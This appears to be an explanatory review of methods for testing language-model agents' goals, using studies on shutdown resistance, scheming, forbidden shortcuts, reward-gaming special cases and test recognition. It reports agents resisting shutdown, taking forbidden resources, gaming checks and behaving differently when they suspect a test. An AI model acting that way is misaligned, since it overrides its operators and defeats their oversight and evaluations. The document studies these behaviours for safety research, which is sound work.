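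The team then told the models that correct answers would earn a donation for a particular entity. On reading-comprehension questions, two models did slightly better for entities they preferred, by less than one percentage point. One did slightly worse, and two showed no clear difference. On longer tasks that required tools, the team found no effect in any model, but Slama and colleagues acknowledge that this is weak evidence that no effect exists. On the computer-security tasks, they ran each model 400 times for preferred entities and 400 times for the others. If the success rate was about 70%, the difference between the two groups has a margin of error of about 6 percentage points, ten times the effect on the reading questions. *Value Leakage* (2026) did find an effect in a task of many steps: models' persistence depended on who would receive the resulting donation.

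A test of incentives gave a clearer negative result. In *When Preferences Fail to Become Incentives*, Zhou and Ackerman (2026) fitted utilities that predicted 94% of seven models' held-out choices. They then asked each model to write essays, grant abstracts, incident reports and translations for a competition. If the model won, a sponsor would fund an outcome that the model had ranked either high or low. Judges who didn't know the outcome preferred the work done for the high-ranked one 51.2% of the time, which is consistent with chance (95% interval 48.7% to 53.6%).

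The models could write better essays, since an explicit appeal to do well won 76.8% of its comparisons. Attaching a harmful cause lowered quality, so the consequences had some effect. But perhaps the models did not believe in the sponsor, and even a model with the goal of saving a thousand lives has no reason to write a better essay if it does not expect the essay to save them.

Abels, Fernández Domingos and Lenaerts (2026), in *Jointly Modeling Preferences and Imperfect Decision-Making in Large Language Models*, compared short choice tests with games of up to five rounds, using the same utility function for both:

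U = m[(1 − a)X + aY] − q|X − Y| + eE

Here X is the model's own earnings, Y is its partner's and E is the effect on the environment. The weights m, q and e measure how much money, equality and the environment count in the model's choices, and a is the partner's share of the weight on money. The fitting also allowed for short-sighted planning, a habit of repeating actions, and random mistakes, so that these would not look like preferences.

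In the choice tests, all three models weighted their own and their partner's money about equally, with an a near 0.5, but in all three games a was close to 0. Suppose a token given away returns 0.6 to the model and 0.8 to its partner. If we ignore equality and the environment, giving the token away is worth 0.2 to a model with an a of 0.5 and −0.4 to a model with an a of 0. The choice tests would therefore predict generous play in the games, but the models played selfishly.

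Perhaps the word "game" and a running score prompt a model to try to win. But the behaviour was consistent enough that preferences and habits estimated from one game helped to predict choices in the others. Observing a model in tasks of several rounds is probably a better way to predict how it will act in other such tasks than asking it to rank outcomes.

### The next action after a fixed transcript

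In a fixed-transcript test, the tester stops a run just before the decisive step, edits one fact in the transcript and samples the model's next action many times. This restores the tester's control over the input without reducing the task to a single question.

In the coding example, the tester stops at a point where one check still fails. The check is right in one version of the record and demands a wrong result in the other. A model whose only goal is to pass the checks will change its program to satisfy the check in both versions, while a model whose goal is a correct program will do so only when the check is right. Suppose the model changes the program in 90% of 200 samples when the check is right and in 60% of 200 when it is wrong. The drop of 30 points, with a margin of error of about 8 points, shows that the mistake in the check affects the model's behavior. The 60% rate is harder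 to interpret, because the model's goal may be to pass the checks or it may have failed to detect the mistake.

These 400 samples all come from one moment in one run, so they provide little evidence about other runs. A tester needs many transcripts for the same reason that a maze test needs many layouts.

A transcript from another model creates a further problem, because the tested model might never have got into that situation. The tester can check by calculating how probable the recorded steps are for the tested model and comparing the result with the probabilities of that model's own runs. The comparison is needed because even the model's own runs are individually improbable. For example, if it takes each of 20 steps with a probability of 0.8, it would repeat the whole sequence only about 1% of the time.

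*Thought Branches* (2025) changed sentences in models' written reasoning in a scenario where a model might resort to blackmail. Handwritten sentences against blackmail, and sentences taken from other models or contexts, had almost no effect. Sentences the model itself produced when it continued from the same point had larger effects. If a tester inserts a sentence the model didn't write and nothing changes, the model may be disregarding the sentence rather than the consideration it expresses. The experiments tested edits to reasoning, not to records of actions, but they suggest starting from the model's own runs and editing what the tools returned, not what the model wrote.

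### Reading correctly and acting wrongly

A model may take in the edited fact but fail to act on it. Li, Krishnan and Padman (2026), in *Reading Right, Acting Wrong*, measured this in 19,663 situations from household simulations, text games, customer service and other tasks. They tested 17 fast systems that choose from a list of actions without writing out reasoning, and compared them with GPT-6.1, which reasons first. For each situation, they asked for the next action and, separately, for facts such as whether the last action had succeeded.

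For the six most accurate systems, 73% to 85% of wrong actions came in situations where the system had answered every factual question correctly. This is partly because wrong answers were rare. JEV, one of the fast systems, answered every question correctly in 83% of situations. It acted wrongly in 21% of those situations, compared with 38% of the situations where it got an answer wrong.

The factual questions may also have missed something the decision required. To rule this out, the team generated 1,200 situations in which an explicit list of rules and a few facts determined the right action. JEV chose correctly every time from a bare list of the facts, but only 79% of the time from the full transcript, even though it answered nearly all the factual questions about that transcript correctly. When the team added JEV's own answers to the transcript, its accuracy rose to 97%. JEV could read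 the facts and apply the rules, but often failed to do both at once. GPT-6.1 had less trouble doing both, and most of its remaining errors came from misreading.

Agents can answer questions about facts correctly without acting on those facts, which seriously complicates tests of goals. In the customer-service tasks, the team edited one field of a record so that company policy required a different action. Four systems answered every factual question about the edited records correctly, yet changed their action in only 22% to 57% of cases. Before concluding that the systems lack the goal of following the policy, a tester should add a short summary of the relevant facts. If the action then changes, the problem was probably in combining the facts, not in the goal.

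The opposite mistake is to treat a different priority as an error. When a customer had just confirmed a change, GPT-6.1 often replied again instead of making the change, which Li and colleagues attribute to caution. In one text game, when GPT-6.1 read the situation correctly but took an action that was counted as an error, that action was as good as the expected one 96% of the time.

All of these were single decisions, mostly in records that scripted experts had produced. In a full run, the agent would see the result of a mistake and could often recover. The team calculated that 86% to 90% of the wrong actions in the household simulation added at most one step to the shortest way of finishing the task.

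### The agent in its environment

The final result of a full task may not show how the agent achieved it. *Position: Behavioral Systems Require Behavioral Tests* (Cherep, Singh and Maes, 2026) describes two coding agents whose programs pass every check, although one agent wrote special cases for the inputs that failed and the other fixed the underlying fault. In the paper's terms, a measure M fails to identify a property φ if two policies can have the same M but different φ. A behavioural test adds a measure of the agents' actions, such as the size and structure of their edits, that differs whenever φ does.

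They argue that tests should now examine the agent in its environment rather than the model alone, because behaviour arises from the interaction between the two. The results above support this, since the same models shared money in one setting and kept it in another. A coding model may also write special cases when it can see the checks and fix the fault when it can't, so a description of its behaviour is incomplete unless it includes what the model could see.

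With this approach, a result about one agent in one environment may not apply after a change of tools, instructions or time limit. The approach also does not replace the simpler tests. If an agent writes special cases, its goal may be only to pass the checks, or it may be unable to find the fault. Cherep and colleagues would examine its actions more closely, but the same actions can fit both explanations. A fixed-transcript test in which a tool points out the fault would help to distinguish them.

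### Obeying an instruction or having a goal

A language model's prompt usually states a goal, whereas a maze agent is given no such instruction. If the model pursues the stated goal, the tester learns that it follows instructions, but perhaps nothing about what it would pursue without that instruction.

Instructions have strong effects. Abels and colleagues gave their models 23 descriptions of what to value, such as only their own money or only the environment. Across the three games, the correlation between the intended and inferred weights ranged from 0.87 to 0.92. But the same instruction did not work equally well in every game. When the prompt told the models to value only the environment, the average inferred weight on it was 0.98 in a game about preventing a shared loss but 0.42 in a game about a shared resource. A tester who used only one of these games would have misjudged how reliably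 the models follow that instruction.

One way to look for preferences that don't come from an agent's instructions is to leave out the goal, as Abels and colleagues did in the runs that produced selfish play. Another is to give opposite instructions and compare how often the agent fails to follow each. Suppose an agent buys supplies from two equally good sellers, X and Y. It buys from Y in 1% of runs when instructed to favour X, but from X in 12% of runs when instructed to favour Y. Careless errors should be about equally common under both instructions, so the difference suggests a preference for X that the instruction doesn't fully override. If the failures were equally rare, the agent might still have a preference, but one too weak to affect its choices when the prompt is explicit.

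### Recognising a test

A language model may also recognise that it is being tested and behave differently as a result. Slama and colleagues list this among the limitations of their study and cite 2025 research in which Claude Sonnet 3.7 often recognised when it was in an alignment evaluation. They say it's unclear how this would have affected their results. Forced choices are especially easy to recognise as tests, because ordinary users seldom ask a model to choose between two unrelated options and answer with one letter.

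A rate measured in tests can be misleading if the model recognises that it is being tested. Suppose a model writes special cases in 30% of runs that it takes to be real work and in 5% of runs that it recognises as tests. If it recognises 80% of the tests, the tester will measure a rate of 0.8 × 5% + 0.2 × 30% = 10%, a third of the rate in real work. More test runs would make this estimate more precise, but it would stay near 10%.

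Sorting the runs by whether the model mentions a test is an unreliable remedy, because a model can recognise a test without mentioning it. What a model writes may also be only weakly related to what it does. For example, when Anthropic edited the records of its models' break-ins, Claude Mythos 5 wrote far more often that its target might be real, but it acted outside the test environment about as often as before.

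A model may also mistake a real system for a simulation and do real harm, as those break-ins showed. So a tester can't dismiss bad behaviour as an artefact just because the model recognised the test, but also can't assume that the model would behave the same way if it believed the consequences were real. Starting a fixed-transcript test from a record of real use removes many signs that it is a test, though the tester's edits may add new ones.

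## Varying the scenario to find what drives a language-model agent

The scenarios in which language-model agents misbehave usually contain many details. The agent may have an employer, a task and a set of rules, and may face a threat of replacement. Any of these could explain what it does. A factorial design extends the cue-conflict pair to such cases. The tester varies several features independently, runs each combination many times, and estimates how much each feature changes the rate of an unwanted action.

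*Are LLMs Vulnerable to Preference-Undermining Attacks (PUA)?* (2026) combined two system instructions with four prompt features that could each be on or off, which gave 2 × 2⁴ = 32 versions of every question. This design is efficient because every run provides information about the system instruction and all four features. If 3,200 runs are spread evenly over the versions, each feature is on in 1,600 runs and off in 1,600. The tester can therefore estimate all five effects about as precisely as if all the runs had been used to test just one.

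### When one feature changes the effect of another

Suppose a tester tells an agent to solve some problems and also to accept a shutdown, and the agent resists shutdown in 16% of runs. When the tester adds a threat to replace it with a newer model, the rate rises to 40%. The agent may want to survive. Or the threat may make the scene look like a puzzle, and the unclear instructions leave the agent to guess whether it should solve the puzzle or give in. If the tester instead drops the threat and states that shutdown takes priority over the problems, the rate falls to 2%, which fits both explanations too. Only the combination of a threat and a clear instruction separates them:

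| | No threat | Threat of replacement |
|---|---|---|
| Unclear instruction | 16% | 40% |
| Clear instruction | 2% | about 7% if the agent wants to survive, 2% if it was guessing |

The 7% figure depends on the assumption that a wish to survive has the same influence under either instruction. With the unclear instruction, the threat multiplies the odds of resistance (resisting runs divided by complying runs) by 3.5, from 0.19 to 0.67. Applying the same multiplier to a 2% resistance rate gives about 7%. If the threat only adds to the agent's confusion, it will have no effect when the instruction is clear. When the effect of one feature depends on another, statisticians call it an interaction. Measuring an interaction as precisely as a single effect takes roughly four times as many runs, because the tester has to compare four small groups instead of two large ones.

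In *Self-preservation or Instruction Ambiguity?*, Rajamanoharan and Nanda (2025) filled in three of these four cells for Gemini 2.5 Pro. The model was working through easy maths problems when a message said that asking for the next one would shut it down. They counted any response other than asking for the next problem as non-compliance. When the instructions only told the model to allow a shutdown, it failed to comply in 16% of 1,000 runs. When they said that shutdown took priority over everything else, it always complied, even when the message added that a newer model would replace it. Two OpenAI models also complied every time under the clear instructions.

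In 89% of the non-compliant runs, Gemini's written reasoning included the question of whether the shutdown message was part of the challenge. This supports the puzzle explanation, and the zeros are evidence against a strong drive to survive. But without the fourth cell, which would pair an unclear instruction with a threat, we don't know whether the threat affected the model. A clear order may also have outweighed a weaker motive. One commenter on their post argued that the model may well infer that avoiding shutdown would help with its task but give more weight to explicit instructions.

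*Incomplete Tasks Induce Shutdown Resistance in Some Frontier LLMs* reports more than 100,000 trials with 13 models, in which resistance also depended on how clearly and strongly the prompt told the model to allow shutdown. Surprisingly, models obeyed this instruction less often when it was in the system prompt, where developers put their standing instructions, than when it came from the user.

### Twelve factors in eleven environments

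The largest study of this kind comes from the UK AI Security Institute. Järviniemi, Makins and colleagues (2026), in *Propensity Inference*, made 628,653 runs with 23 models in 11 environments, which they built from six basic scenarios. The model typically works as an office assistant or reviews security alerts, and has an opportunity to do something its operators would not want, such as withholding a message from them. The team varied 12 factors:

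| Strategic | Non-strategic |
|---|---|
| Whether the instructions give the model a goal | Instructions to avoid misaligned actions |
| Whether its goal conflicts with what the humans want | Instructions to act independently or to consult humans |
| Threats to replace or restrict the model | Advice on how to reason |
| Whether humans will review its actions | Amount of irrelevant material |
| Whether the unwanted action would work | Date of the scenario |
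| Whether humans can read its reasoning | Label for the reasoning section |

A strategic factor is one that should matter to an agent pursuing a goal, because it changes how much the unwanted action would help achieve that goal. The team acknowledges that deciding which factors are strategic is a judgement call.

Some factors had as many as eight settings, so there were more than seven million combinations, and each run used a randomly drawn one. The statistical model assumes that

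odds of the unwanted action = exp(b + c₁ + c₂ + … + c₁₂)

Here b is the baseline for a particular model and environment, and each c depends on the setting of one factor. Changing a setting therefore multiplies the odds by a fixed amount, whatever the other settings are. The team used Bayesian statistics to estimate a range of plausible values for each of these numbers.

According to UK AISI's *How do environmental factors impact AI behaviour?*, the most influential strategic factors were giving the model a goal and creating a goal conflict, each with an odds ratio of roughly 1.5. An odds ratio of 1.5 raises a 10% rate to 14%, or a 50% rate to 60%. Instructions to avoid misaligned actions and instructions about independence also had large effects. The date and the label for the reasoning section had very little effect.

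To compare the strategic and non-strategic factors, Järviniemi and colleagues measured how much the strategic ones improved the statistical model's fit to the data. They averaged the improvement from adding the strategic factors first and from adding them after the non-strategic ones, then divided that average by the improvement from all 12 factors. The strategic share was slightly over half on average, and between 30% and 70% for most of the 17 language models with enough data. It did not clearly rise or fall with capability. The exact share means little, because a different choice of factors would have changed it.

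The effects of individual factors varied a lot between models. More irrelevant material made Anthropic's models misbehave more often and Meta's less often, and hardly affected Google's. Goal conflict had by far the largest effect on three Claude 4.5 models, mostly because of one environment. In it, a user asks the model to send an email opposing a purchase. The team counted not sending the email as the unwanted action, but the models often asked the user for clarification first, which may be sensible. When the team left out this environment and three other debatable ones, the effects of goals and goal conflicts shrank a lot in the more capable half of the models. The apparent trend towards greater sensitivity to goal conflict is therefore weak evidence that capable models increasingly pursue their own goals.

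The statistical model also has no interaction terms, so it cannot separate the two explanations of shutdown resistance. The team tested a few interactions involving whether the action would work and found nothing significant, but did not look further. In a handful of cases, they estimated that a fuller version of the model explained about half of the predictable variation on average. Interactions may account for some of the rest.

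### Scenarios built to produce the behaviour

The models typically never misbehaved in the first versions of these environments, so the team changed the scenarios until they did. Selecting scenarios this way can create false effects. Suppose an agent misbehaves in 5% of runs whether or not anyone threatens it. A tester tries 20 wordings of a scenario that includes a threat, makes ten runs with each, and keeps the wording with the highest rate of misbehaviour. There is an 83% chance that at least one wording will show a rate of 20% or more. If the tester then removes the threat and the rate returns to 5%, the threat seems to have caused most of the misbehaviour.

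This is the winner's curse again, and fresh runs with the threat would correct it. Fresh runs would not help, though, if the chosen wording really does work best together with a threat. Järviniemi and colleagues reduced this second problem by trying each change on randomly drawn combinations of factors and randomly chosen models. But they drew some settings, such as goal conflict, more often than others, so the scenarios may still suit those settings slightly better.

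### A shortcut beside the official route

In *Instrumental Choices*, Wiedermann-Möller, Dung and Andriushchenko (2026) gave agents seven computer tasks, each with an official route and a shortcut. For example, an agent short of budget could cut services and request an extension, or take credits from another team. The shortcuts resembled behaviour that would help with many goals, such as acquiring resources or avoiding shutdown. Ten models did each task three times under each of eight conditions, for 1,680 runs. Fixed checks on the state of the computer, not a judge, determined whether the agent had taken the shortcut.

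| Condition | Shortcuts in 210 runs |
|---|---|
| Baseline: shortcut forbidden but useful, official route open | 4 |
| Baseline, and the agent is observed | 6 |
| Baseline, but with a vague rule about the shortcut | 14 |
| Baseline, but success is critical | 4 |
| Success is critical, with existential framing | 3 |
| Shortcut permitted and useful | 17 |
| Shortcut permitted but useless | 1 |
| Shortcut forbidden, official route blocked | 37 |

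Overall, agents took the shortcut in 86 runs, or 5.1%. That includes 18 runs in which they had permission.

The two conditions with permission work like the maze with and without a locked door. The agents rarely took the shortcut unless it was useful, so they probably wanted it as a means to finishing the task. Blocking the official route had the largest effect. In 74 of the 83 shortcuts that a later review of the records confirmed, the agent had tried the official route first.

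Stressing the importance of success made no difference, but agents completed nearly 99% of tasks whenever the official route was open, so they didn't need the shortcut however much success mattered. Higher stakes might still matter when the official route is blocked. The design cannot show whether they do, because it mostly changes one feature at a time and covers only 8 of the 72 possible combinations.

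Two Gemini models accounted for 57 of the 86 cases in which a model took a shortcut, and three of the seven tasks accounted for 73. Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.5 never took a shortcut in 168 runs each. The Gemini models took shortcuts 14.8 percentage points more often than the others. Wiedermann-Möller and colleagues resampled whole tasks to get a 95% interval of 5 to 27 points, which is wide because there were only seven tasks.

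In a small follow-up with the two Gemini models and the three tasks, the agents took the shortcut in 13 of 18 runs when the official route was blocked. A reminder to report obstacles, an explicit rule, and an approved way to record that the task was blocked each cut this to 4 of 18. The agents may therefore have taken some of the original shortcuts because they assumed they had to finish the task somehow.

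### Sixteen stages of training

Varying the scenario shows when an agent misbehaves, but not where the tendency came from. Reinforcement learning is an obvious candidate, since it rewards whatever gets a task done. *Questioning Instrumental Convergence in RLVR* (Alparslan, Tanwisuth and Petterson, 2026) studied OLMo-3-7B-Think, an open model whose developers released copies (checkpoints) from different stages of training. The model first learned to imitate example answers, then to prefer better answers to worse ones. Its developers then used reinforcement learning, rewarding answers that a program could check, such as solutions to maths problems.

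The team gave 16 checkpoints the same 76 prompts, on topics such as evading shutdown and hiding unwanted behaviour. GPT-4o judged whether each answer showed the behaviour in question. The test therefore measures what the model writes about such situations rather than how it acts in them.

| Checkpoint | Answers showing the behaviour |
|---|---|
| After imitation | 25.0% |
| After preference training | 38.2% |
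| Reinforcement learning, step 50 | 38.2% |
| Step 200 | 46.1% |
| Step 800 | 22.4% |
| Step 1,375 | 17.1% |
| Final model | 11.8% |

Alparslan and colleagues conclude that the behaviour increases early in reinforcement learning and later falls below its starting level. The evidence for the early increase is weak. Reinforcement learning began from the preference-trained model, which was already at 38.2%, and the five checkpoints before step 200 averaged 37%. So most of the rise came from preference training, and the peak at step 200 may be partly due to chance.

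The decline is better supported. Between the imitation stage and the final model, 13 prompts stopped producing the behaviour and 3 started. If changes in either direction were equally likely, a split this uneven would occur about 2% of the time. The rate also fell in a larger model from the same family, from 35.5% to 22.4%. However, the team limited answers to 1,024 tokens (words or pieces of words). If later checkpoints wrote longer reasoning, the limit may have cut off more of their answers before they reached a plan.

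The results also depend on a single judge, GPT-4o, because a second judge, Gemini 2.0 Flash, provides almost no confirmation of its scores. The two agreed on 75.0% of answers after imitation, 55.3% at step 200 and 88.2% for the final model. A judge that never found the behaviour would have agreed with GPT-4o on 75.0%, 53.9% and 88.2%. After imitation and for the final model, the average gap between the two judges' scores also equals GPT-4o's average score, as it would if Gemini had given every answer a zero.

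The study provides no evidence that this kind of reinforcement learning made OLMo-3 more prone to such behaviour. We can infer little from it about reinforcement learning on long tasks with tools, where acquiring resources or avoiding interruption could earn reward.

### What a higher rate can mean

We would expect a strategic factor to raise the rate of an unwanted action if the agent is pursuing a goal, but other explanations often predict the same rise. *SchemeArena* (Ruan, Nair and colleagues, 2026) varied two factors in 400 scenarios: whether the agent had a long-term goal, and whether it was under pressure, for instance from a warning that failure would lead to its replacement. With neither factor present, a judge found scheming, the covert pursuit of a misaligned goal, in 22% to 32% of runs, depending on the model. Pressure alone added 2 to 8 percentage points. A long-term goal alone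 raised the rate to between 74% and 81%, and adding pressure made little further difference.

The goal has a very large effect, but it came from the instructions. In one example, the agent's instructions gave it the long-term goal of making others depend on it so that it would stay in use. An agent that schemes after reading this may be following the instructions as it interprets them. Ruan and colleagues also kept a scenario only if at least one model had schemed in it with a goal and a hint present, so the rate of scheming would probably have fallen somewhat without the goal even if the goal had no effect.

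Role-play is harder to rule out because a long message about replacing the AI system changes the agent's incentives but also suggests what kind of story this is and how an AI character in it might behave. A tester can separate the two by changing one without the other, for example by having the message announce the replacement of a different AI system. An agent protecting itself would have no reason to respond, while one following the story might act as before. Järviniemi and colleagues did include threats to other systems, but they grouped them with milder threats to the model itself, so their results don't distinguish self-protection from role-play.

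The tester can also vary whether the unwanted action would work, which changes the incentives but leaves the story almost untouched. Doing so had only a small effect in *Propensity Inference*, which the team takes as some evidence that the models were not strongly driven by consequences. However, the cues were often subtle, and the models may have missed them. In *Instrumental Choices*, the usefulness of the forbidden shortcut mattered a great deal, but it was useful for finishing the user's task. Together, the two studies are decent evidence that models use forbidden means to do what someone asked of them, but much weaker evidence that they act for goals of their own.

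People disagree about how much that distinction matters for safety. In the discussion of the shutdown experiments, one participant argued that if a model's goals come from its instructions, developers can add a rule that always takes priority. Another replied that almost any goal gives a capable agent reasons to avoid shutdown and gain power, so an agent that works this out again in each conversation is nearly as dangerous as one with a lasting drive.

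Some researchers now treat explaining a bad action as a separate investigation. *Model Incrimination* describes a procedure in which investigators list possible causes, including benign ones, and then test them. The paper also provides six environments for practice.

### Judging by another model

Nobody can read 600,000 transcripts, so most of these studies use a language model to judge them. Järviniemi and colleagues gave GPT-5 a specific description of the unwanted action in each environment and revised it until GPT-5 rarely made mistakes. But even a correct label can be misleading. In one environment, where models had to review records for cheating, 51% of runs counted as misbehaviour, but many of the models had simply not read all the records.

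Ruan and colleagues report that the judge in *SchemeArena* had an accuracy of 83.03% against human labels. Its precision, the share of its positive verdicts that were right, was also 83.03%, and it found 100% of the true cases. These three figures can occur together only if the judge classified every run in the sample as scheming. The sample therefore doesn't show that the judge can recognise a harmless run, although in the experiment it did classify most runs with neither a goal nor pressure as not scheming.

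If a judge makes mistakes equally often in every condition, differences between conditions look smaller than they are, as with accidental contact in the mazes. A judge that responds to the factor under test is a greater danger. Suppose an agent misbehaves in 10% of runs with or without a threat, and the judge catches every case. Suppose the judge also wrongly flags 2% of harmless runs without a threat and 12% of those with one, because the threat makes harmless behavior look suspicious. The measured rates would be 11.8% and 20.8%. The odds of misbehavior would appear to nearly double, a larger effect than *Propensity Inference* reports for goals and goal conflicts. A tester can reduce this bias by removing the threat from the transcript before the judge sees it.

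Fixed checks avoid this bias but produce other errors. In two runs of *Instrumental Choices*, the check appears to have misclassified a command that only read a file as an attempt to change it.

### From constructed scenarios to real use

The rates in these studies are not estimates of how often models misbehave in ordinary work. The overall rate in *Propensity Inference* was 21%, but the team built the scenarios to produce misbehaviour and deliberately oversampled the settings most likely to cause it. The 5.1% in *Instrumental Choices* gives equal weight to eight conditions that are surely not equally common. If the official route were blocked in one task out of 20 and the baseline applied to the rest, the same data would give an overall rate of about 2.7% (0.95 × 1.9% + 0.05 × 17.6%).

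Even that calculation assumes that an agent behaves the same way in a real office as in a constructed one. The effect of a factor may carry over better than the rate, because artificial features shared by all versions of a scenario partly cancel out in the comparison, unless they change the effect. For instance, a model that recognises a test may ignore a threat it would otherwise act on, or respond to it more dramatically.

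Better scenarios can help. Kroiz, Singh and colleagues (2026), in *How to Design Environments for Understanding Model Motives*, found many ways a scenario can be contrived and recommend working to rule them out. Wiedermann-Möller and colleagues followed that paper's principles, which include making the user's intention clear and not nudging the model towards the bad action. The models clearly mentioned a possible test in only about 0.7% of the transcripts, though they may have suspected one without writing it.

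*AutoHoney* goes further by placing opportunities to misbehave in the code of real software projects. This makes the setting much less artificial, but the tester still adds the opportunities, so the results show what an agent does when one arises, not how often one arises in real work. Estimating that frequency requires records of ordinary use.
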